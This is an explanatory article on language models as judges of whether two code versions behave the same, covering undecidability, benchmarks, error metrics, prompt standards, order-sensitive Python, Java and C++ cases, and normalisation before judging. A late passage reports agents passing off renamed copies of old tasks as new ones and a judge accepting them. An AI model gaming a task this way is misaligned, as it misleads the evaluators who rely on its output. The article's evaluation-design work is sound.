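# Language models as judges of whether two versions of code do the same thing

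## The task and why evaluations give it to a language model

Code-equivalence judging means showing a language model two pieces of source code and asking whether they behave the same way. Researchers who test coding models use it when a model has repaired, reorganised or translated code and they need to know whether the result does what a trusted version does. The Python code below counts the words in a text after removing the tags that mark bold type.

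```python
def strip_tags(text):
    return text.replace("<b>", "").replace("</b>", "")

def count_words(text):
    return len(text.split())

def word_total(text):
    clean = strip_tags(text)
    return count_words(clean)
```

A coding model might tidy it into this:

```python
def count_words(text):
    return len( text.split() )

def strip_tags(text):
    return text.replace("<b>", "").replace("</b>", "")

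def word_total(text):
    plain = strip_tags(text)

    return count_words(plain)
```

The second version changes the spacing, renames the local variable `clean` to `plain`, and swaps the order of the two helper functions, but it does the same thing as the first. Python looks up each helper by name only when `word_total` runs, and by then both exist, so their order in the file makes no difference. The name of a local variable has no effect outside its function.

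Suppose, though, that the last line of the tidied code were `return count_words(text)`. This is a smaller change than moving a helper, but it introduces a bug because the function now counts words with the tags still in place. Both versions return 2 for the input `<b>one</b> two`, but for `one <b> two` the original returns 2 and the new one returns 3. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from similar-looking harmless and harmful edits. The harmless edits include renaming a variable everywhere and swapping two independent statements. Their harmful counterparts rename the variable in only some places, or swap two statements when one needs the other's result.

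A *code version* is the state of a function, file or repository at one moment, and a *pair* is two versions being compared. The *reference version* is the one that the other has to match. Here it is the original word counter, but in other cases it may be the fix that a project's developers accepted. The *evaluated model* is the model whose code is being graded. The *judge* is the language model that receives the pair and outputs a verdict on whether the versions are equivalent.

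*Functional equivalence* means that two versions of code show the same observable behaviour for every valid input, even if they use different algorithms or run at different speeds. Merge sort and insertion sort, for example, both turn the same list into the same sorted list. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) uses them as an example of equivalent code with little text in common. Which inputs are valid can depend on assumptions, which developers often leave unwritten. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) mentions a year field that accepts any integer although its developers only ever expect positive ones. Whether two versions that differ only for the year −5 are equivalent depends on that assumption. Which behaviour counts as observable is also open to interpretation, and evaluations usually have to tell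 the judge which differences to ignore.

### No program can settle every pair

No program can take any two versions of a piece of code and always determine correctly whether they do the same thing. For any program P, we can write one version of a function that runs P, throws away the result and returns 0, and another that just returns 0. The two are equivalent exactly when P eventually finishes, so a perfect equivalence checker could also determine whether any program finishes or runs forever. That is the halting problem, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program solves it for all cases. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

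Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, described programs by the set of values they produce. He proved that no general method can decide from a program whether its set has a given property, unless all such sets have the property or none do. The difficulty remains even when every program is compared with the same reference version, because by one of Rice's corollaries, no procedure can even list all the programs that produce a given set of values.

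However, the result is about all programs at once, and Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". Anybody who knows Python can settle the word counter in a minute. Undecidability rules out a method that answers correctly for every pair, but it does not make a judge wrong on any particular pair or show how hard the pairs in a real evaluation are. A prover can stay reliable by leaving some pairs unanswered, but a language model that always returns a yes or no will be wrong on some pairs, whatever its size.

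Many studies replace the question with an easier one. Ugare and Chandra define two patches (sets of edits to a repository) as *equivalent modulo tests* if each test in the repository's test suite either passes for both or fails for both. Anyone with a working copy of the repository can check this by running the suite, but it is a weaker property than behaving the same on every input. If the only test of the word counter used `<b>one</b> two`, the buggy version would be equivalent to the original modulo tests but still miscount other texts.

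### Where evaluations ask the question

Bug fixing is one task where evaluations use a language model as a judge. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with the fix that the developers accepted. An agent (a model that works through a repository with tools, over many steps) writes its own fix, which rarely matches the accepted one line for line. Ugare and Chandra give a judge both patches and ask whether they would produce the same test results. The judge may browse the repository but may not run its code. They avoid running it mainly because a training run needs verdicts on a great many patches, and each execution needs an environment that somebody has to set up.

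Refactoring means restructuring code without changing its behaviour, so evaluating it always raises the question of equivalence. *CodeTaste* (2026), a study of whether models can refactor code as well as people do, includes case studies in which Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, compares two agents' work with the reference refactoring. It is prompted to assess how much of the reference refactoring each agent achieved and whether the agent preserved functional correctness.

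A restoration task starts from code with part of it removed. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted the bodies of functions in real repositories, kept their names and parameters, and had agents write the bodies again. They kept a restored version only if it passed every test that the human original passed and still failed the tests for a bug that the original contained, so they treat the two versions as functionally equivalent. They then had a judge, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, look for differences in behaviour, and it found some. For example, an agent might add a check that raises an error on inputs the human code accepted, or silently substitute an empty value where the human code would have raised an error.

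Those differences seem to have affected later work on the code. Patel and colleagues gave agents a follow-up bug to fix, once in the human version and once in the restored one, and analysed 405 cases in which only one of the two attempts succeeded. Where the restored code handled inputs or errors differently, the odds that the successful attempt was on the human code were 1.83 times as high. This is a correlation, and the judge could trace the failed test to the difference in only about a fifth of the cases examined. Still, all the pairs had passed a filter that most evaluations would accept as proof that two versions do the same thing.

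The same question arises when code is translated from one programming language to another, but the two versions have less text in common. *MatchFixAgent* (2025) describes a system in which a model analyses the two versions and a coding agent then checks this analysis by writing and running tests in both languages. The agent gives a verdict and repairs the translation if it finds a difference.

### Why not compare the text, run tests or prove it?

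Exact text comparison takes almost no compute, but it rejects the tidied word counter at the first moved line. Scores that measure partial overlap are more forgiving, but they can rate broken code above correct code. *CodeJudge* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a function that should sort the letters inside each word of a sentence. One candidate nearly copies the reference but is broken because it omits the step that joins the sorted letters back into words. Another is correct but builds its words one character at a time, in a much longer loop. CodeBLEU, an overlap score that also takes the structure of code into account, gives the broken candidate 0.852 and the correct one 0.851. The older BLEU score, which only counts shared runs of words, gives them 0.779 and 0.231.

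Ugare and Chandra tested how well a cut-off on text-similarity scores could separate correct from incorrect patches, using a standard Python tool on 200 agent patches, half of them correct. The best cut-off classified 73% of the patches correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because they chose the cut-off using the same 200 patches. Comparing syntax trees, which represent the grammatical structure of code, removes differences in layout, but Oza and colleagues note that it also works poorly when code has been rewritten in another form with the same meaning.

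The usual way to check whether two versions of code do the same thing is to run tests, which is hard to beat where a good suite exists. A test that fails on only one version is concrete evidence of a difference, but passing tests are weaker evidence of equivalence because a suite covers finitely many inputs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified, generating new tests to expose differences between each agent's patch and the accepted one. Of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the accepted patch. Some of those differences may be harmless, since two reasonable fixes can differ on cases the issue never mentioned. More seriously, 7.8% of all patches were counted as correct despite failing the test suite written by the project's own developers.

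Tests also need an environment where the code builds, its dependencies install, and any outside service it calls has a stand-in. Tong and Zhang give web scraping as an example of a task where setting this up takes extensive effort. Maveli and colleagues object more broadly that evaluation by execution does not scale to codebases as complex as those in real software projects.

A formal proof of equivalence covers every input, but it requires someone to first express the code's meaning in mathematical terms, including the rules of the language and the behaviour of every library involved. Ugare and Chandra consider this impractical for arbitrary repositories that mix languages and frameworks. Formal proof has had partial success on narrower problems. *Faultless* (2026) presents a checker for decompilers, which turn compiled machine code back into readable source. The checker compares the recovered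 function with the original and usually returns a result in under a second. It proves equivalence for just over 50% of the truly equivalent pairs when the compiler has not optimised the code, and for just over 43% when it has. An evaluation that counted every unproved pair as a failure would mark about half of the correct answers as wrong.

A judge that reads code avoids each of these requirements. It needs no build, test suite or formal model, it can ignore a renamed variable, and one prompt can serve several languages. However, its verdict is not guaranteed to be correct. Ugare and Chandra give an example from Django, a Python web framework, where two patches both try to print the last two digits of a year before 1000. One calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters, while the other computes the remainder after dividing by 100. The first patch crashes because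 the file it modifies defines its own function named `format`, which expects a date instead of a number. With Python's built-in `format`, both patches would print "76" for the year 476, and a judge reasoning from the two patches alone called them equivalent. The judge got the right answer only when its instructions made it look up the definition.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of error. It can call two versions equivalent when they behave differently (a *false equivalence*), which gives the evaluated model credit for broken code. It can also call them different when they behave the same (a *false difference*), which denies the evaluated model credit for sound code. The table shows invented results for a judge on 200 pairs whose true status is known.

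| | Judge says equivalent | Judge says different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly equivalent | 90 | 10 (false differences) | 100 |
| Truly different | 30 (false equivalences) | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

*Sensitivity*, written s, is the share of truly equivalent pairs that the judge calls equivalent, here 90/100, or 0.90. *Specificity*, written c, is the share of truly different pairs that it calls different, here 70/100, or 0.70. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (90 + 70)/200, or 0.80. In most studies the true status comes from running tests, so a pair can be labeled equivalent when it differs in a way the tests miss.

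Some of that 0.80 would arise by luck. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the part that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters can be a judge and a person, two judges, or, as here, a judge and the true labels. The true labels are "equivalent" for 50% of the pairs, and the judge's verdicts are "equivalent" for 60%. If the judge gave its verdicts at random in those proportions, it would match the labels on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50 of the pairs. It actually matches them on 0.80, so κ = (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, find kappa easier to read in terms of disagreement. Here the judge and the labels disagree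 on 20% of pairs, which is 0.4 times the 50% expected by chance, so κ = 1 − 0.4 = 0.60.

A judge that says "equivalent" every time would have an accuracy of 0.50 on the same 200 pairs. It would be less useful for an evaluation than flipping a coin, which would have about the same accuracy but catch about half of the broken code, while this judge would catch none. Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, found that Mistral-7B, a small and now old open model, behaves much like this. On a benchmark with equal numbers of equivalent and different pairs, its accuracy was 0.51. On the researchers' own collection of human-written programs, where they scored the two kinds of pair separately, it was right on 100% of the equivalent pairs and 2% to 3% of the different ones.

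Milder cases are harder to notice. A judge with s = 1.00 and c = 0.60 scores 0.80 on a balanced set, and so does a judge with s = 0.60 and c = 1.00. The first accepts 40% of the broken code, while the second accepts none of it but rejects 40% of the sound code.

Accuracy also depends on the share of pairs that are equivalent, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the evaluated model is good and 180 of the 200 pairs are truly equivalent. The judge from the table, with s and c unchanged, would be right on 162 + 14 = 176 pairs, an accuracy of 0.88. The judge that always answers "equivalent" would score higher, at 0.90, although its kappa is 0 and the kappa of the judge from the table is 0.47.

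## Which differences the judge is told to ignore

Whoever writes the judge's prompt decides what "the same" means. Suppose a coding model changes the body of `count_words` to `return len(text.split()) or 1`. The new version gives the same count for every text with at least one word, but returns 1 instead of 0 for an empty text. The prompt in *SCRBench* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about code changes, defines equivalence as having "the same output for any given input", so the correct verdict there is "different".

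*Functional Entropy* (2026), a study on predicting whether generated code is correct, uses a looser prompt. The prompt tells the judge to ignore "minor variations in edge case handling", which would seem to cover the empty text. But it also tells the judge to treat versions that give different outputs for the same inputs as not equivalent, and its decision rule is whether the versions would "generally produce the same results". A judge could follow these instructions carefully and return either verdict.

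A judge's error rate therefore depends on the standard it is told to apply. A verdict of "equivalent" on the same pair can be wrong under one prompt and correct under another. A judge can also misread the standard. Sun and colleagues attributed one of the errors they analysed to this, in a category that includes treating a pass on every test of a programming-contest site as proof of functional equivalence.

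### Three standards for the same pair

The *SCRBench* standard is the strictest about inputs. Two versions count as different if their outputs differ on even one input, however rare. Read literally, though, the standard covers only the code's output, and it leaves unclear whether an exception or a deleted file counts as output.

A standard based on the *observable contract* specifies which differences the judge should ignore. The contract is everything that code calling a function could notice: the value it returns, the exceptions it raises, and side effects such as writing to a file or changing a list that the caller passed in. *CodeWalk* (2026), a benchmark that builds longer Java programs out of shorter ones, uses a similar standard. The two programs must have "the same observable behavior for the same inputs", "regardless of variable/class names or formatting". Contract prompts often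 include exemptions like this one, which can make them more lenient than the literal standard about small differences.

Equivalence modulo tests is the loosest of the three. Even two patches that break the code in different ways can count as equivalent. Running the test suite gives a definite answer to score the judge against, without paying people to label pairs. Ugare and Chandra chose this standard for that reason, and their template for the judge's reasoning starts from its definition. But a judge that has spotted a difference still has to work out whether any test would expose it, which it can hardly do without seeing the tests.

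The table applies the three standards to changes in the word counter, assuming that its only test checks the count for the input `<b>one</b> two`. Here, the first standard refers to the returned value.

| Change to the word counter | Same returned value for every input | Same observable contract | Same test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renames `clean` to `plain` | Same | Same | Same |
| Returns 1 for an empty text | Different | Different | Same |
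| Writes each text to a log file | Same | Different | Same |
| Raises `ValueError` instead of `AttributeError` for `None` | Unclear | Different | Same |

The standards can't be ranked simply from loosest to strictest, because in the log file example the contract standard catches a change that the "every input" standard lets through. The result in the last row depends on whether `None` counts as a valid input, just as the earlier example depends on whether the year −5 does.

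### How clone types fit in

Software engineers had already sorted similar pieces of code, which they call *clones*, into four types to help find duplicates in large projects. As Maveli and colleagues define them, type-1 clones differ only in layout and comments. Type-2 clones may also differ in names, data types and literal values (numbers or strings written directly in the code). Type-3 clones may have statements added, removed or modified. Type-4 clones behave identically but differ in syntax, control flow or even programming language.

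Only type 4 requires the same behaviour. The other three types describe how similar the text is, and similar code can behave differently. Replacing `round(x, 2)` with `round(x, 3)` gives a type-2 clone that returns different numbers. The text of the buggy word counter, which calls `count_words(text)` instead of `count_words(clean)`, is also nearly identical to the original. A prompt telling the judge to ignore all type-2 differences would therefore tell it to ignore wrong constants and some wrong variables.

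Maveli and colleagues assign clone types only to edits that preserve behaviour. In their benchmark, renaming a variable is type 2, adding code that never runs or rewriting `a > b` as `b < a` is type 3, and turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop is type 4. They do not count pairs as clones if the edit swaps `+` for `-` or `and` for `or`, although a purely textual definition of type 3 would include them.

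*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) divides sameness differently, into equivalence of the written text, of the syntax tree, of the instructions and of the function computed. Renaming a variable breaks only textual equivalence. The paper also points out that there may be few meaningful ways to change an algorithm, but usually infinitely many superficial ones. A prompt therefore can't list every difference to ignore. It has to give the judge a general test for which differences matter, and rulings for the cases where people would apply that test differently.

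### Ten labels instead of yes or no

Patel and colleagues wrote a prompt of this kind for the restoration experiment described earlier. Their framework, CodeThread, tests whether agents have more trouble building on agent-written code than on human-written code. Across four models and four benchmarks, success on the follow-up task was lower with the agent-written version in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The length and complexity of the restored code did not predict which attempts would fail, but differences in input and error handling did. The researchers used the labels to find these differences.

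The judge receives the human's and the agent's versions of the restored functions, along with any edits each made elsewhere. It has to choose one main label from ten.

| Label | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Only layout, comments or local names | `clean` becomes `plain` |
| Style | The form of the code, with the same operations in the same order | A loop becomes a list comprehension |
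| Algorithm | The operations, with the same contract | Recursion becomes a loop |
| Input gating | A check that stops the main work on some inputs | The agent adds an error for `None` |
| Silent fallback | The data that the main work runs on | `d.get(key, 0)` replaces `d[key]` |
| Error handling | How exceptions arise or spread on the same path | One version catches an error that the other lets through |
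| Return shape | The type or structure of the result | `None` instead of an empty list |
| External effects | Output, or changes that other code can see | One version sorts the caller's own list, the other a copy |
| Extra edits | Unneeded changes outside the restored functions | The agent also edits an unrelated file |
| Incomplete | The agent left a function unfinished | The body is only `pass` |

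Patel and colleagues group the labels "equivalent", "style" and "algorithm" together as functionally compatible. Type-1 clones and type-2 clones with renamed local variables fall under "equivalent", while many type-3 and type-4 clones fall under "style" or "algorithm". The next five labels describe behavioural divergences, and input gating, silent fallback and error handling account for the 1.83 odds ratio.

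Reducing the labels to a yes or no requires choosing which labels count as a difference. When Patel and colleagues checked whether differences had carried over into the follow-up work, they excluded only the pairs labelled "equivalent" or "style". That left 2,153 of 2,517 pairs, including those labelled "algorithm", which by definition have the same contract. A rate of functional equivalence based on the same labels would have to count the "algorithm" pairs as equivalent.

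Several labels can apply to one pair, so the prompt ranks them and the judge takes the first that fits. "Incomplete" comes first, followed by the five divergences in the order of the table, then "extra edits", "algorithm", "style" and finally "equivalent". If an agent harmlessly rewrites a whole function but also adds one check for `None`, the pair is labelled "input gating". This order suits a search for divergences because harmless changes can't hide a harmful one, but the main labels undercount whatever comes late in the order. If a version both rejects some inputs and returns a different type, the main label records only the rejected inputs. The judge can list the other difference as a secondary label if separate code supports it.

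The general criterion is whether "a caller could, in principle, write a test that distinguishes" the two versions. Most of the detailed rulings follow from this criterion. A cache that a function discards when it returns falls under "algorithm", but a cache stored where later calls can read it is an external effect. An added check is input gating if it makes a function exit before its main work, and a silent fallback if the function carries on with a default value instead.

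Other rulings exempt differences from the test. Changing an exception's type counts as error handling, but rewording its message without changing the type counts only as style. A caller could easily write a test that checks the wording, and some projects do. Patel and colleagues evidently decided that such differences rarely matter, but they count a new message as an external effect if it reveals internal information. They also treat rewording a log message as style, and adding or removing the call that writes to the log as an external effect.

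Suppose one version runs A if `x == 0` and B otherwise, while the other runs B if `x > 0` and A otherwise. They agree unless `x` is negative. The prompt counts this branch swap as an "algorithm" difference, because seeing that the versions match requires knowing which values `x` can take. That is sensible if `x` is a length, which can't be negative. But if `x` is a bank balance, the versions can behave differently, and the judge may not be able to tell from the functions alone which case applies.

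The scheme also has no obvious label for code that computes the wrong number. The buggy word counter neither rejects an input nor substitutes a default, it handles errors as before, and it still returns an integer. For a changed number in a loop or condition, such as `x < 5` becoming `x < 10`, the prompt allows a choice of labels, including "algorithm", which counts as compatible. This matters little in CodeThread, where every restored version had already passed the tests for existing behaviour. An evaluation that used the prompt without first running such tests would need another label, because wrong results would be the most important difference to detect.

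### When order, layout and names matter

"Ignore formatting and declaration order" sounds like a safe instruction, and it gives the right verdict on the tidied word counter. It fails where a language gives order or layout a meaning. Python has several such cases, starting with a name that a file defines twice:

```python
def greeting():
    return "Hello"

def greeting():
    return "Good morning"
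```

Calling `greeting()` returns "Good morning", but after swapping its two definitions it returns "Hello". According to *Function definitions* in the Python documentation, a definition is a statement that binds the name to the function when Python executes it, so the later definition replaces the earlier one. It is easy to define the same name twice by accident in a file with hundreds of functions.

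Moving a single function can also change what it does:

```python
fee = 5

def price(amount, extra=fee):
    return amount + extra

fee = 6
```

Here `price(100)` returns 105. If the function moves below the last line, the same call returns 106, because Python evaluates default values when it reaches the definition, not at each call. The Python documentation's *More Control Flow Tools* has a similar example.

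Order matters inside some classes too. Python's data classes generate routine methods from a list of fields:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(order=True)
class Version:
    major: int
    minor: int
```

`Version(1, 9)` means version 1.9. Swapping the two fields makes the same call create version 9.1. Callers that name the fields explicitly avoid this problem, but the swap also changes how versions sort. The Python documentation's *dataclasses* page specifies that the generated comparisons go through the fields in the order they are defined, so version 1.9 would sort after version 2.0.

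Reordering lines can change behaviour in other languages too. Java initialises a class's static fields (those shared by the whole class) from top to bottom. If a class `Config` sets `static int base = 10` and then `static int limit = Config.base * 2`, the limit is 20. With the lines swapped it is 0, because `base` still has its default value when Java computes the limit. C++ initialises an object's members in the order in which the class declares them. If a constructor sets `size` from its argument and `capacity` to `size * 2`, declaring `capacity` first makes the program read `size` before it has a value. Reordering the constructor's list of initialisers, by contrast, changes nothing. In CSS, which styles web pages, the later of two conflicting rules wins if they have equal priority otherwise. When `.note` makes text red and `.urgent` makes it blue, an element with both classes takes its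 colour from whichever rule comes last.

A rule to ignore order can be too broad even in a tool that compares code without a language model. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes an interface that shows people how an agent's code changed between attempts. To hide cosmetic changes, it compares syntax trees after deleting calls to `print` and sorting the keys of every dictionary, on the grounds that "key order does not affect functionality". Key order doesn't matter when code only looks up values by key, but Python dictionaries remember their order, so a program that prints one or turns it into the columns of a table gives a different result after a reordering. Ignoring key order is a reasonable shortcut for a person skimming an agent's changes, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether two versions are equivalent.

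Layout has fewer exceptions, but they are common in everyday code. Python uses the whitespace at the start of a line to decide which statements belong together, as the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis* sets out:

```python
for word in words:
    count = count + 1
    print(count)
```

This prints a running count. Without the spaces before `print`, it prints only the final one. Blank lines in a Python file have no such effect, so the one that the coding model added to `word_total` is harmless. In JavaScript, which adds some missing semicolons automatically, a line break can do the damage:

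```javascript
function total(a, b) {
    return
        a + b;
}
```

In JavaScript, a line break right after `return` ends the statement, so a function with its sum on the next line returns `undefined`. *CodeWalk*'s instruction to ignore formatting is fairly safe in Java, where line breaks and indentation between statements have no effect. The same instruction in a Python prompt would make the judge ignore indentation changes that cause real bugs.

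An exemption for names can also be too broad. Renaming a local variable is harmless, but Python callers can pass arguments by parameter name, and renaming the parameter breaks those calls. The Python documentation recommends positional-only parameters, which rule out such calls, so that library authors can change the names later. Patel and colleagues limit their exemption to local variables, which avoids the problem.

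None of these judge prompts mentions declaration order. A similar exemption does appear in a judge prompt for formal mathematics. In Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, the judge compares statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and has instructions not to penalise differences "in names, order of hypotheses, or notation". A theorem's hypotheses are its assumptions, and listing them in another order leaves the mathematical content unchanged. Program code needs a narrower exemption, for example:

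The judge is told to ignore changes in layout and in the order of declarations if they cannot affect behaviour. A change of order counts as a difference if it can change which definition or rule takes effect, an initial value, the order of parameters or fields that other code relies on, or the order of visible effects. A change of layout counts if it changes how the language groups or ends statements, or the contents of a string. The judge is also told to ignore new names for local variables, but not for anything that other code can refer to by name.

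This wording removes the conflict between telling the judge to ignore order and telling it to report differences in behaviour. Nobody has tested it, and it doesn't fill gaps in the judge's knowledge of the programming language.

### Asking about one claim instead of the whole change

A precise standard is of little use if the evaluation depends on a different question. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (Anand, 2026) shows how much this can matter for the memory of coding agents. An agent may store claims about a repository, such as that a certain function returns a tuple, and must discard any claim that a code change makes false. One method is to ask a judge whether the change preserves behaviour and distrust the stored claims if it does not.

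Anand used test functions as the claims. A claim is true if its test passes, so checking it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Finding false claims took care, because projects that run their tests automatically don't accept commits (saved changes to a repository) that leave a test failing. Anand found no claims that had become false among the 1,005 whose tests the commit had left unchanged. The false claims came from commits in which developers had changed the behaviour and rewritten the test, so Anand ran the old test on the new code. Anand ran each test ten times before the commit and ten times after it, and discarded those with inconsistent results. The final collection has 10,369 claims from 23 Python libraries, and commits had made 184 of the claims false.

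The main comparison uses 604 claims from 17 libraries that Anand had not looked at while developing the prompts. Commits had made 151 of these claims false. Five models answered two questions about the same diffs, the texts of the code changes. The first was whether the diff preserved behaviour for existing callers. New functions and internal refactoring counted as harmless, while changed return values, exceptions or ordering counted as differences. For the second, the models also saw the claim and decided whether it still held.

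The table gives each model's precision, the share of the claims it flagged as false that really were false. A model that flagged every claim would score 0.25.

| Model | Does the diff preserve behaviour? | Does this claim still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.291 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.329 | 0.810 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.321 | 0.705 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.322 | 0.952 |
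| Claude Opus 5 | 0.309 | 0.974 |

When asked about behaviour, every model did only slightly better than flagging everything, and Opus 5, the most expensive, did worse than three cheaper models. Flash-Lite caught 104 of the false claims when asked about behaviour and 108 when asked about the claim, but the number of true claims it flagged fell from 254 to 28.

When Anand showed Flash-Lite and Opus 5 the claim but still asked whether the diff preserved behaviour, precision rose by less than 0.02 for both, so the extra information in the claim probably explains little of the improvement. The one other difference between the prompts was that the claim prompt told the models to flag a claim if there was "ANY plausible way" for it to fail. This should have led to more false alarms, but there were far fewer. Memorised repositories are also an unlikely explanation, because the improvement held on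 88 claims from commits made after the models' training data ended. On those claims, the same two models scored 0.34 and 0.28 on the behaviour question, and 0.75 and 0.91 on the claim question.

A precision of 0.3 doesn't measure how well these models judge equivalence, because Anand collected many claims for each commit and applied one answer about the diff to all of them. If a commit changes one function, a correct answer also flags every claim about other functions. In one case, a commit to the library more-itertools removed an argument check from the function `nth_combination`. A model correctly answered that behaviour had changed, but the stored claim was about a different function, `all_equal`, which the commit didn't touch, so the answer counted as a false alarm.

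The scores on the claim question also depend on how often claims become false. Anand chose the 604 claims so that a quarter were false, but in the full collection fewer than 2% were. At that rate, Flash-Lite's precision would be about 0.17 on the claim question and 0.02 on the behaviour question. Most of its warnings would be false alarms on either question, but the claim question would produce far fewer false alarms.

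Counting every verdict of "different" as a failed repair is the same mistake when evaluating bug fixes, because a fix can remove the bug and still behave differently from the accepted fix elsewhere.

Khaitan and colleagues avoided this by asking their judge separately whether each Lean statement correctly expressed a passage from a mathematics paper and whether it matched the statement that the project's own mathematicians had written. Of the theorem statements that one model wrote and Lean accepted, 107 got full marks on at least one question, but only 59 got them on both. One statement, for instance, correctly expressed a bound on factorials but was more general than the project's version. A second judge agreed with the first on 94.0% of the verdicts about matching the project's statement and 83.2% of those about the passage.

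## How a pair of versions is turned into a verdict

Once the prompt has defined "the same", an evaluation still needs rules for what to show the judge and what to do with its answer. Ordinary programs can do much of this work. They should run first, because they settle some pairs with almost no compute and leave only the rest for the judge. The example is again the word counter, with its tidied version and the buggy one that counts the words in `text` instead of `clean`.

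### Extracting the code and checking that it parses

Coding models often return code in the middle of an explanation, or as a patch to a repository. A program has to extract the code or apply the patch to the right commit, then extract the same functions from both versions. Errors at this stage are easy to mistake for errors by the evaluated model. For instance, if the program drops an import line, the judge will correctly report that the new version crashes, even though the evaluated model wrote working code.

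The program then checks that both versions parse, that is, follow the language's grammar. This takes a fraction of a second, and a version that fails can't be equivalent to a reference version that runs. A judge is less dependable at catching grammar errors. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of security fixes in Go, JavaScript and Python. It found that the models "frequently overlook grammar errors" and that superficial similarity often misleads them, so the study relied mainly on running tests. In a replay study described below, a judge also approved code that does not parse.

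Parsing catches only some broken code. If the coding model renames `clean` to `plain` in the first line of `word_total` but not in the last, the file still parses, and Python raises a `NameError` only when somebody calls the function. A formatter can't replace the parser. Black's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that this widely used Python formatter may format some code that Python rejects.

### Removing harmless differences

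A formatter rewrites code in one fixed layout, so running it on both versions should remove differences in spacing. Black turns `len( text.split() )` back into `len(text.split())`, but it leaves the blank line in `word_total` because it allows single blank lines inside functions. It also keeps a list spread over several lines if the last item is followed by a comma, and it doesn't remove extra parentheses inside an expression. Two versions that differ only in layout can therefore still differ after formatting. Black's style also changes every January, so the same release has to format both versions.

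Comparing syntax trees avoids these problems because the trees leave out blank lines, ordinary comments and extra parentheses. Black's *The Uncompromising Code Formatter* explains that, after formatting, Black checks that the new code has a valid tree "effectively equivalent to the original". If it finds a problem, it reports an error and leaves the file unchanged. Users can skip the check with `--fast` to save time.

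The check allows a few differences that Black's developers consider harmless in practice. Black tidies the whitespace in docstrings (the descriptions at the top of functions), adds or removes parentheses in `del` statements, and may move comments that Python can store in the tree as type information. The check is useful even in a mature formatter. Black's *Change Log* lists a fix for a case in which Black merged two comments onto one line and its output failed the check.

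An evaluation can apply the same comparison to two versions of a program:

```python
import ast

def same_tree(old, new):
    return ast.dump(ast.parse(old)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(new))
```

`ast.parse` raises an error if the code doesn't parse, so it also covers the previous step. Docstrings stay in the tree, so a program has to delete them separately. Patel and colleagues count docstring changes as cosmetic, which is usually right, but some command-line tools read their list of options from a docstring.

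For the word counter and its tidied version, `same_tree` returns `False`, because the helpers are in a different order and `clean` has become `plain`. Two more rules remove these differences. The first sorts neighbouring function definitions by name, provided that no name occurs twice and that the definitions have no decorators, default values or type annotations, which can run code when Python reaches them. This leaves alone the cases described earlier in which order matters. The second rule gives local variables numbered names in the order in which they first appear. It keeps parameter names, which callers may use, and skips functions that look up their own variables by name, for example through `locals()`. Both versions now become:

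```python
def count_words(text):
    return len(text.split())

def strip_tags(text):
    return text.replace("<b>", "").replace("</b>", "")

def word_total(text):
    v1 = strip_tags(text)
    return count_words(v1)
```

The evaluation can record "equivalent" without calling a judge model. The buggy version gives the same text except for its last line, `return count_words(text)`, so the judge compares two versions that differ by one word instead of a page of moved functions.

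Such rules can't safely remove every harmless difference. Patel and colleagues treat a changed version number in a class as cosmetic if nothing ever reads it, but a program can't easily check that. A cautious normaliser keeps the difference and leaves the decision to the judge. Keeping a harmless difference only adds a call to the judge, whereas removing a real one creates a false equivalence that the judge can't catch. One easy safeguard is to run the project's tests on the normalised reference version, which should still pass them.

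After normalisation, a judge's error rate covers only the pairs left over, which are harder on average. The judge's sensitivity will therefore probably be lower on these pairs than on the full set, even if the evaluation as a whole makes fewer mistakes.

### Asking about each difference separately

A program can also list the remaining differences, so that the judge answers a question about each one instead of giving an overall impression. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with written instructions instead of code. An agent gets a task from an existing test suite and has to write a new task that exposes similar behaviour in a particular model. The obvious shortcut is to return the old task with new names and numbers.

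To catch new tasks that are only renamed copies of old ones, the harness (the program that runs the evaluation) compares the two tasks' instructions word by word. It sends every passage that differs to the judge, Claude Opus 5, which labels each one as a renaming or not. If all of them are renamings, the new task scores zero. It also scores zero if its verifier, the code that grades solutions, differs from the old task's verifier only in names and docstrings.

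Luo and colleagues added this test after a vaguer instruction failed. In an early run, the judge accepted tasks whose instructions differed from the original only by ten swapped nouns, on the grounds that a solver would face a substantially new problem. Six of eight such tasks shared 74% to 94% of the original's words in the same order. Listing the differences made that argument much harder to defend. The judge must still assess the task for itself if any passage adds or removes something a solver must work out. One task shared 62% of its words with the original and was still acceptable, because the five passages that differed added work such as date arithmetic.

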